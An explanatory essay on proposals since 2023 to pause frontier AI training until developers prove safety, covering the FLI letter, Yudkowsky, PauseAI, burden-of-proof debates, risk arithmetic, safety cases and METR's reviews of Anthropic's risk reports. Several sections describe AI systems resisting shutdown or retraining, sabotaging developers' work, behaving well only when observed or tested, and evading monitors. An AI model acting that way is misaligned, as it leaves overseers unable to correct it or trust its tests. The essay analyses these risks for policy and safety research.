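# The case for making frontier AI developers prove safety before training more powerful models

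## What pause advocates have asked for since 2023

Since March 2023, a loose alliance of researchers, campaigners and nonprofit organisations has argued that AI companies should not train more capable systems until someone has shown that doing so is safe. Most of them want the companies themselves to show this. Their proposals are usually called a "pause", although advocates disagree about how long it should last and whether any evidence could end it.

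The argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A company produces such a model in a training run, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. During the run, software adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on its training data. Engineers do not program the model's behaviour directly, and they learn much of what it can do only by testing it. Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend is a separate research problem called alignment. Pause advocates hold that nobody has solved it for systems more capable than people.

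"Burden of proof" is a legal term for the duty to supply the evidence. Whoever bears the burden loses if the evidence is missing. In the United States, for example, a drug manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration evidence, mostly from clinical trials, that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The agency does not have to prove that the drug is harmful, and if the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how strong the evidence must be.

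A company with enough chips and money can begin an AI training run, and anyone who thinks the run is dangerous has to make the case against it. Some campaigners also compare AI to medicine. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles whose signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, says "Like drugs, chatbots must undergo pre-deployment testing". It lists tests for harms such as increased suicidal thinking, to be done before release. Pause advocates want limits to apply earlier, to the training run itself, because they fear that a capable enough model could do damage before it is released.

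### Six months to write the rules

The campaign began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The institute has since counted 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few researchers at DeepMind, one of the laboratories that would have had to pause.

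The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to start immediately, last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

During those months, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard taken from criminal law. A footnote cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Their wording is milder, saying that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of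 computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

The letter puts the burden of proof on developers by saying they should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. The required confidence rises with the size of a system's possible effects, so a modest model would need a weaker case than a very powerful one. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems, and wrote "That point is now" in response.

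Readers thought the letter asked for much more than this, and nine days after its official date the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute's staff explained that they did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Their demand applied to the "very small pool of actors" able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4.

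They also addressed the lack of a definition for "more powerful than GPT-4". They suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for the resulting model's power, and applying the pause above some threshold, which they did not specify. As a precedent, they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where biologists agreed on rules for resuming research after halting certain experiments.

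The main weakness of the proposed pause is its length. The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. But it conceded in the same document that the governance measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". By its own account, then, a pause short enough to preserve the leading companies' advantage was also too short to finish the work that justified it. The words "at least" leave room for an extension, but the letter doesn't say what happens if the protocols aren't ready after six months, or require that training stay stopped until developers prove safety.

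### A halt without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, declined to sign the letter and explained why in a TIME article on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March, but Yudkowsky describes it as published the same day as his article, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the date Bengio signed.

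Yudkowsky respected the people who had signed the letter and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter discussed "human-competitive" intelligence, while he was concerned with what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. He wrote that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI under anything like current conditions is that everyone on Earth dies.

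He thought survival was possible in principle, but it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insight, and he saw no plan for getting them. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first work on artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. He thought making superhuman intelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everybody, could easily take half that long. That would be about thirty years, or sixty times the minimum pause the letter asked for. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he expected nobody to survive the first serious failure here.

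So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. States would enforce the ban, bombing data centres as a last resort. He would consider one exemption, for systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where they could talk or plan. He would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

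Yudkowsky comes closest to the language of proof when he compares AI with civil engineering. He wrote that if regulators held AI to the standards of rigour that apply to a bridge for a few thousand cars, the whole field would shut down the next day. However, a bridge builder who meets those standards may build, and Yudkowsky describes no standard that would allow an AI company to proceed. Two days later he added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

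### Approval before training and again before release

PauseAI, a campaign group that the Dutch activist Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, worked out the details of the licensing system that the open letter had only suggested. PauseAI (2024) proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A developer would need the agency's approval to begin a large training run, and a second approval to deploy the finished model.

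At the first gate, the rule is that developers may train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed". A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, that is, arithmetic operations;
- its developers can expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

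The tests overlap, but each can catch models that the others miss. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10^25 FLOP, although it has only a tenth of the parameters that the first test allows. The third test covers developers who surpass GPT-4 through better methods while staying under both numerical limits. It is the hardest to apply because someone has to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

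At the second gate, the agency would permit deployment only once a model shows no dangerous capabilities, judged by agreed standards and by independent red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. PauseAI adds that such evaluations alone are not enough. The scheme would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

Parts of the proposal are rough. The agency would approve training runs "above a certain size", with one billion parameters as the example, which is a thousandth of the figure in the first test. Models of that size can run on a phone. Taken literally, the proposal would require the agency to process a great many harmless applications, and PauseAI does not explain what a developer must show for models between the two figures. In a later version, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a threshold of 86% on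 MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which is about what GPT-4 had scored. A regulator could measure that, but developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so the threshold is now well below the frontier and would cover many ordinary models.

PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, and says that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". On this point it goes as far as Yudkowsky. Even if the problem is solved, PauseAI wants controllable AI built and deployed only under strong democratic control. PauseAI (2026) turned this into a veto that would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it is safe, and object to the instructions or values its makers had given it.

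### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

No pause followed the letter, and GPT-4 soon stopped being a useful marker of the frontier. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated 27 March 2026. The statement's operative text is a single sentence, with more than 71,000 signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

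The change of trigger narrows the demand considerably. A company could train a model far beyond GPT-4 and still comply, as long as it was not developing superintelligence. It is unclear where superintelligence begins. The statement's preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the definition in Hardin requires only "most". There is no compute threshold, and Yudkowsky's old worry that a laboratory could cross the line without noticing applies fully to this version.

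The statement is firmer than the letter in another respect, because it sets no fixed duration. If the consensus never forms, the prohibition stays, so a lack of evidence counts against whoever wants to build. Russell, who signed the statement, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. The text supports this reading, which puts the burden of proof on developers, although safety is only one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

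The second condition, public support, is easier to measure. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That figure is a better guide than the claim by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported the unregulated status quo from 100%, but people can reject the status quo without holding any view on superintelligence.

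PauseAI moved in the same direction. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal to possible funders, its leaders da Rui and Fournes describe their ultimate aim as averting a catastrophe, which to them means that nobody builds superintelligence before people have learned to control it and make it safe. PauseAI still publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. Its leaders call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would back a better instrument if one appeared. They keep to a single demand because they think a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policies.

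They also write that they ask for a treaty and "never a unilateral pause". In its 2024 and 2025 proposals, PauseAI had urged individual countries, above all the United States, to act "right now", while conceding that no country would keep acting alone for long. The organisation has not entirely dropped that position, since Fournes, its chief executive, elsewhere encourages every government to act within its own borders and to press Washington to join.

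The simplest version of the demand, a pause, has spread furthest. PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's London office, its UK director told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and about the risk of extinction. In October, KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a nationwide American protest for a freeze on rapid AI development. About a thousand people marched to Downing Street on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The turnout is evidence of public support for a pause, but it does not show which conditions for ending one those supporters would accept.

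### Where the demands part ways

| Demand | What triggers the rule | What must be shown | Who judges | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter of March 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | That systems following shared protocols are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Independent outside experts, who audit and oversee the protocols | The passing of at least six months; no rule if the protocols are not ready |
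| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Any large training run, under a compute ceiling that falls over time | Nothing that a developer could submit | Nobody | No stated end |
| PauseAI, proposal of October 2024 | More than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4 | Before training, guaranteed safety; before deployment, no dangerous capabilities | An international AI safety agency | Approval of the particular system; possibly never |
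| Future of Life Institute, statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Scientists and the public, with no named body | Both conditions being met |

Yudkowsky is the exception because he calls for a prohibition, with no burden of proof that developers could meet. A drug manufacturer whose trials succeed can sell the drug, but Yudkowsky offers developers no such route to approval. He names no body that would review their evidence and no result that would be sufficient. He shares the premise that nobody has shown further training to be safe, and that this ignorance is reason enough to stop. Anyone who cites him in support of licensing frontier training relies on that premise but leaves out his call for a prohibition.

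However, his position is closer to the others' than the word "approval" suggests. PauseAI accepts that the first gate may never open. Its 2026 veto and the institute's condition of public buy-in could each block a developer with a flawless technical case, because the remaining objection would be political and no safety test could resolve it.

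## Why they say developers should carry the burden of proof

Advocates defend these proposals with overlapping reasons, which fit together into one argument. It has four premises:

1. A capable enough AI system could cause a disaster that nobody can undo, so developers cannot count on learning from a first failure.
2. In other industries where failures kill people, makers have to show that their products are safe.
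3. AI developers know more about their systems than anyone else and profit from them, so they should pay for the evidence.
4. The risk falls on everyone, and most people have not agreed to bear it.

If all four claims hold, developers should wait before training more powerful models whenever evidence of safety is missing. Critics dispute each claim, although some who reject the first still want developers to carry the burden of proof.

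### A failure nobody can learn from

Yudkowsky expects nobody to survive the first serious failure because he thinks people could not correct a system much more capable than themselves. If such a system pursued a goal its makers had not intended, it would have a reason to stop them from shutting it down or retraining it, since either would keep it from reaching that goal. If it stopped them, they would learn what had gone wrong too late to fix it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

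The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered the open letter within days. They called its dangers speculative and thought it distracted from problems with existing tools, such as people trusting inaccurate output too much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they went further and disputed the idea that there would be no second chance. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. That would leave time to notice and correct failures. Their argument depends largely on whether a system must be widely adopted before it can do great harm. An agent that can break into computers over the internet could harm an industry that has not adopted it.

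Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues who wrote a well-known 2021 paper with them on the dangers of language models also objected to the letter, which had cited their work. In a 2023 statement, they wrote that the harms of AI come from the people and companies deploying it now, and that talk of powerful digital minds was hype. Bender repeated the charge in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Although the four rejected the extinction scenario, their statement also put the onus of making safe tools on the companies that build and deploy them.

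*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi that tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe and no less about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public attention, but legislators have less time than survey participants and may still have to choose between these concerns.

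Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, refused to sign the letter because he disagreed with its premise. He has compared regulating superhuman AI today with regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had built one. He thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues a different design. His objection depends on a forecast about language models, and their rapid progress since 2023 counts against it. Even if he is right, the problem is only postponed until a design like his succeeds. He expects to control such a system through objectives built into it. Pause advocates want developers to demonstrate that kind of claim.

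The premise does not require that AI could cause human extinction. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, rejected that possibility but ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Humanity could recover from such a disaster, but the deaths would be permanent. The critics have given reasons to think such a disaster is unlikely but have not shown that it is impossible, so it matters how likely it is and what people would give up by waiting.

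### How other industries came to prove safety

Yudkowsky compared AI with bridges, while other advocates compare it with drugs or aircraft. This kind of comparison came under attack in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's US branch, argued there that AI companies should carry the burden of proof, which had wrongly fallen on the public. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, asked why the companies should carry it.

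Barnett pointed out that inventors of nearly every earlier technology had been free to build without first proving safety. Governments restricted DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos only after wide use had revealed the damage. US law did not require proof of safety even for medicines until 1938. He favoured targeted rules once people had more experience of AI, and until then he wanted AI's critics to show why it differed from other technologies.

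Another participant replied that Western countries have for decades made manufacturers ensure the safety of houses, bridges, electronics and toys. Barnett answered that those rules, too, followed years of use and visible harm. Both descriptions are fair. Chemical Engineering and News' *The Burden of Proof* describes how society once treated technology as "innocent until proved guilty", then began to expect innovators to show that their products had no harmful side effects. Even established industries such as cars, pesticides and detergents had to do so.

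The drug law of 1938 fits Barnett's account. Congress passed it after a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, killing about a hundred people, and it protected people who took medicine afterwards. A country can improve its rules this way only if it survives the first disaster, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would survive one caused by AI. History is therefore strong evidence for anyone who expects early AI failures to be small, but it cannot settle the matter for anyone who shares his doubt.

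The debate came closest to agreement when one participant proposed dividing the burden of proof. People worried about a technology would first have to show that it could be dangerous in principle, and each maker would then have to show that its own product is safe. Barnett thought this made sense, but he concluded that it favoured having an agency review particular systems over a pause, which seemed to him to require proof that AI in general can be safe. Another participant saw little difference between the two if the pause lets any developer submit its evidence and proceed. PauseAI's licensing scheme nominally allows this, but Yudkowsky's moratorium does not, so Barnett's criticism applies fully to the moratorium.

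Drug regulation can also harm people. An agency can approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one, and only the first mistake has victims whom reporters can identify. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration count the people who died waiting for a treatment, as well as the drugs that companies never developed because approval would have cost too much. For this reason, some supporters of AI audits prefer to cite aviation, where too much caution mostly costs money. Changing the example doesn't answer the criticism, because if advanced AI would speed up medical research, people would die when it is delayed, as they do when a good drug is delayed.

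The history of genetic engineering raises a different problem. The Future of Life Institute had cited the Asilomar conference as a model for a pause. Miller (2023), who criticises American biotechnology policy, blames "uninformed and ill-founded concerns" for rules that singled out organisms by the technique used to modify them, regardless of their traits. He calls this "an unfortunate precedent" that still burdens regulation worldwide. A compute threshold is similar because it depends on how much computation a developer uses, not on what the model can do. Advocates can reply that regulators can judge only the process before a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet. Still, Miller's account is a reason to write in advance how regulators will drop such a rule if the fear behind it proves mistaken.

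### Who should produce the evidence

Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, made the best-known argument from knowledge and incentives in *Shifting the burden of proof* (2023). Some people in the field assumed that a model was safe unless evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, found evidence of danger. Wasil called this "the wrong norm to adopt". He wanted developers to supply positive evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it.

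When a test finds no dangerous ability, either the model lacks it or the testers failed to bring it out. Proponents argue that if this result counts as proof of safety, a company benefits from giving testers too little time or access. If the company has to prove that its model is safe, they say, weak testing hurts its case, so it has a reason to pay for better tests.

Lawyers have proposed something similar for AI that has already caused harm. In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, Hiller and Sewell propose that courts presume certain opaque systems used in critical areas of life malfunctioned unless the developer or vendor rebuts the presumption, because these companies are best able to explain how the system reached its decision. Another reason is wealth. A University of Oxford lecture on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm should not delay protection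 against it, asks why a member of the public or a protest group should bear the burden when the other side is a large corporation with money and influence.

One objection is that a government could close much of the gap in knowledge without moving the burden of proof, by giving outside testers access to models, usage records and computing power. Another is that a developer that stands to profit from approval has a reason to present weak evidence as strong. Drug regulators handle this conflict of interest by having the manufacturer pay for the trials while the agency judges the results. Wasil's proposal divides the work the same way, so his case still holds despite both objections if the reviewers are independent and know enough to notice when a developer overstates its evidence.

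Wasil's argument is weaker for training than for release. His post covered only existing models, although he thought a full system would probably need checks before training as well. A developer with a finished model can run thousands of tests that outsiders cannot. Before the training run, the developer knows its own plans and the results from smaller models, but has no more experience of the new model than anyone else. It can still pay for research into what the new model might do, and it is still the one that profits, so the argument at that stage has to rely more on incentives.

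### Whether anyone has agreed to the risk

Unlike a patient who can refuse a dangerous operation, people cannot opt out of a disaster that reaches everyone, and no company has asked the public for permission to risk one. Since all eight billion people cannot be asked for their consent, advocates use polls to gauge it.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the poll in which 64% wanted to delay superintelligence. The question made safety the condition for going ahead, and few people would say they want an unsafe superintelligence. Wording and method had affected earlier poll results too. In the week after the 2023 letter, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. When the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll, it found 51% support.

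The institute also campaigns for the policy that its poll supports, so independent surveys matter more. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article, cites an NBC News poll in which American voters took a negative view of AI. That agrees only loosely with the institute's result, because a voter can dislike AI for its effect on jobs and have no opinion about who should carry the burden of proof before a training run. Americans are also more pessimistic about AI than people in most countries that Ipsos has polled, and the risk would extend beyond the United States.

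Barnett doubted that public opinion should decide such matters. In a survey of 20 countries, majorities in Russia, Italy, India and South Korea called genetically modified food unsafe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. This is a good reason not to use polls to decide whether a model is safe. It is a weaker reply to the argument about consent, because a patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon has estimated the risk correctly.

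In later comments, Barnett responded to the objection that AI companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives. The objection assumes that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which he does not find compelling here. People who will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured have not consented to a delay either. Supporters of regulation can reply that the disease kills those patients, whereas a developer would be responsible for a disaster it caused. Anyone who accepts that distinction has a reason to favour waiting that does not depend on the odds of disaster. For everyone else, the argument depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm from going ahead.

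### When proceeding is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *B* be the gain from proceeding now instead of waiting, *L* the loss that waiting would avert, and *p* the chance of that loss. A developer who proceeds gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and causes the loss *L* with probability *p*. The expected result is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only if

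*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose the loss from a disaster, *L*, is 99 times *B*, the loss from getting the benefits of advanced AI later. Proceeding is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1%. If waiting would avert only half of *L*, the limit rises to about 2%. *B* can be far smaller than the total value of advanced AI, because a cure that arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 still helps people from then on.

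Barnett disputes all three quantities. For *B*, he argues that faster medical progress could save many people alive now, including members of his own family. He also doubts that delay would make AI much safer, which would shrink *L*. For *p*, he puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at around 1%. That figure cannot be used as *p*, however, because he counts AI systems as intelligent life, so a future in which AI had killed every human would not be an extinction by his definition. One of his reasons for optimism is that artificial life could survive almost anywhere, which would not protect humans.

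The formula can include the deaths that Barnett has in mind. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, the assumption most favorable to speed, and that a ten-year wait would remove the danger completely. Of the roughly eight billion people now alive, 600 million would die during the wait, but waiting would save the other 7.4 billion from a possible disaster. Proceeding saves more lives only if *p* is below 7.5%. If the wait removes only half the danger, the limit is about 14%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, and more than a third gave at least 10%. Their estimates therefore fall on both sides of the 7.5% limit.

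The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets much higher limits on acceptable risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. A person who stands to gain 1,360 years and lose 40 should accept any risk of death below about 97%.

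| Illustration | *B* | *L* | Proceed only if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is 99 times the gain | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The same, but waiting averts half the loss | 1 | 49.5 | about 2% |
| Ten-year wait that removes the danger | 0.6 billion lives | 7.4 billion lives | 7.5% |
| Ten-year wait that removes half the danger | 0.6 billion lives | 3.7 billion lives | about 14% |
| Bostrom's simplest model | 1,360 years per person | 40 years per person | about 97% |

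The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most pause advocates propose something in between. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can improve during a delay, and the best course is often to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. Pause advocates would stop much earlier because they fear that a system could become dangerous during training or testing, in which case Bostrom's pause would come too late.

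Bostrom's result also depends on leaving out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he included them and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Barnett gives less weight to such reasoning because he thinks nobody can reliably predict how today's choices will affect the world millions of years from now.

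Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any number on *p*. They argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count, no accepted theory to derive a figure from, and no record showing that forecasters can predict such events well. If they are right, neither developers nor campaigners can show whether the chance is above or below 1%. The decision then depends on where the limit is set. With a limit of 1%, a developer who cannot tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% has not shown that proceeding is worth the risk. With a limit of 97%, the same uncertainty would favour going ahead, because even most people who fear AI put the chance of disaster lower than that.

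## What would count as showing that a model is safe

A government that puts the burden of proof on developers must also decide how much proof is enough. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute used two different standards, proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" and the weaker OECD standard of no "unreasonable safety risk".

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how sure a decision-maker has to be, so a juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty must still acquit. "Unreasonable risk" describes how much danger may remain, and it lets the decision-maker weigh that danger against the benefits. Regulators approve new cars even though road traffic kills more than a million people a year. Most manufacturers can show that the risk from their cars is reasonable, though none could show beyond a reasonable doubt that its car will never kill anyone.

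A regulator can combine the tests by choosing a tolerable level of risk and then asking for near-certainty that a model stays below it. The letter doesn't set that level because it doesn't define "safe".

### Risk limits and the evidence to meet them

The most developed proposal, *Affirmative safety* (2024), fills this gap with numerical limits on risk. A regulator would list the kinds of disaster it wants to prevent and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would have to show that their activities keep the risk of each disaster below its limit. The example limits include 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons or a widespread loss of control over AI. The last limit is a thousand times stricter than the 1% limit in the earlier example.

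The proposal borrows from nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. The example limits for AI don't specify a time period, so the yearly risk would depend on how many models companies released. If they released a hundred frontier models a year and each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 every year. Nuclear engineers can also estimate their risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable records.

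Developers could draw on four kinds of evidence, of which behavioural tests are the most familiar. In one such test, a novice gives a model feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only how to produce answers the novice would accept. People supervising a superhuman system would be in the novice's position.

Because a model might behave well only when it detects an observer, developers would also study its internals. To show that their methods work, they might be given 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs and have to identify, from internal activity alone, which ones would disobey when unobserved, without being told how many there are. The researchers who made the proposal conceded in 2024 that no research on internals had yet added much to an argument for safety.

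Ideally, evidence about the training process would be mathematical guarantees, built into the design, that the resulting model stays within certain bounds. Nobody has a method that gives such guarantees for frontier models. Finally, a company would have to show that it can keep thieves from copying the model, that its staff take safety seriously, and that it can respond quickly in an emergency. Inspectors already assess safety culture at nuclear plants by interviewing staff and watching them work.

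A safety case connects this evidence to a conclusion. It might begin with the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its developer's work, then list the ways it could. For each one, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes these three types of argument and a fourth for far more powerful systems, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have already proved credible. A reviewer can then dispute a particular step or identify a way the model could cause a catastrophe that the developer overlooked.

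### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several documents of this kind. In a 2025 pilot report, it examined whether its deployed models might, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read the unredacted report and agreed.

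METR had more reservations by March 2026, when it reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted that the risk was very low but thought several steps in the argument were weak (METR, 2026). It worried that the model had noticed when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in those tests less informative. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

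The reviewers' next verdict was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how people in the company used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the submitted evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

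So METR believed that the risk was very low and that Anthropic had failed to show it. Under a strict burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to return with better evidence. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR became available only after release, so a company waiting for permission could not have offered it.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. According to a summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Models scored so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer measure further progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026)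 pointed out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to guard its public mission, could have requested an outside review but did not.

### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose 10% of new systems are unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of the unsafe ones and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe. The test catches 80 of them and passes the other 20, along with all 900 safe systems. Of the 920 that pass, 20 are unsafe, or about 2.2%.

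More generally, if *u* is the chance that a system is unsafe before testing and *s* is the share of unsafe systems that the test catches, the chance that remains after a clean result is

*u*(1 − *s*) / (*u*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *u*).

| Chance that the system is unsafe before testing | Share of unsafe systems caught | Chance that it is unsafe after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | about 2.2% |
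| 10% | 91% | just under 1% |
| 10% | 99% | about 0.1% |
| 50% | 80% | about 17% |
| 50% | 99% | just under 1% |

People who start with different estimates of the danger can accept the same test result and still disagree about whether to proceed. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate that a model is unsafe would need a test that misses fewer than one in about 11,000 unsafe systems to lower that estimate to 1 in 100,000.

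Testers would also have to show that their test is that good. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 91% of unsafe systems, they would have to try it on about 32 unsafe systems and catch every one. For the stricter limit, they would need about 33,000. Researchers can deliberately build flawed models to try the test on, but those may be easier to catch than a model that went wrong by accident.

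Combining tests helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. Two independent tests that each catch 80% would reduce the 2.2% to about 0.4%. But a model that recognises when it is being tested might pass both. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Safeguards may keep an unsafe system from causing a disaster, so the chance of disaster can be lower than the figures in the table. But a developer relying on safeguards also has to supply evidence that they work, and Anthropic's faulty filter shows that a company can be wrong about this for months.

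### Evidence before the model exists

PauseAI wants a guarantee of safety before a training run, when nobody can yet test the new model's behaviour or examine its internals. Developers can still submit evidence about their security, emergency plans and training methods, but most of the case for safety has to rely on earlier models and forecasts.

An accurate forecast of a model's overall performance does not reveal which dangerous abilities it will have. OpenAI accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do at predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. But it also reported a task on which performance had been falling as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

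In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also cover future models within a set scope, as METR noted in its review. The argument is reasonable for a model that differs little from its predecessor, but much less convincing for the large jumps in capability that pause advocates want to prevent.

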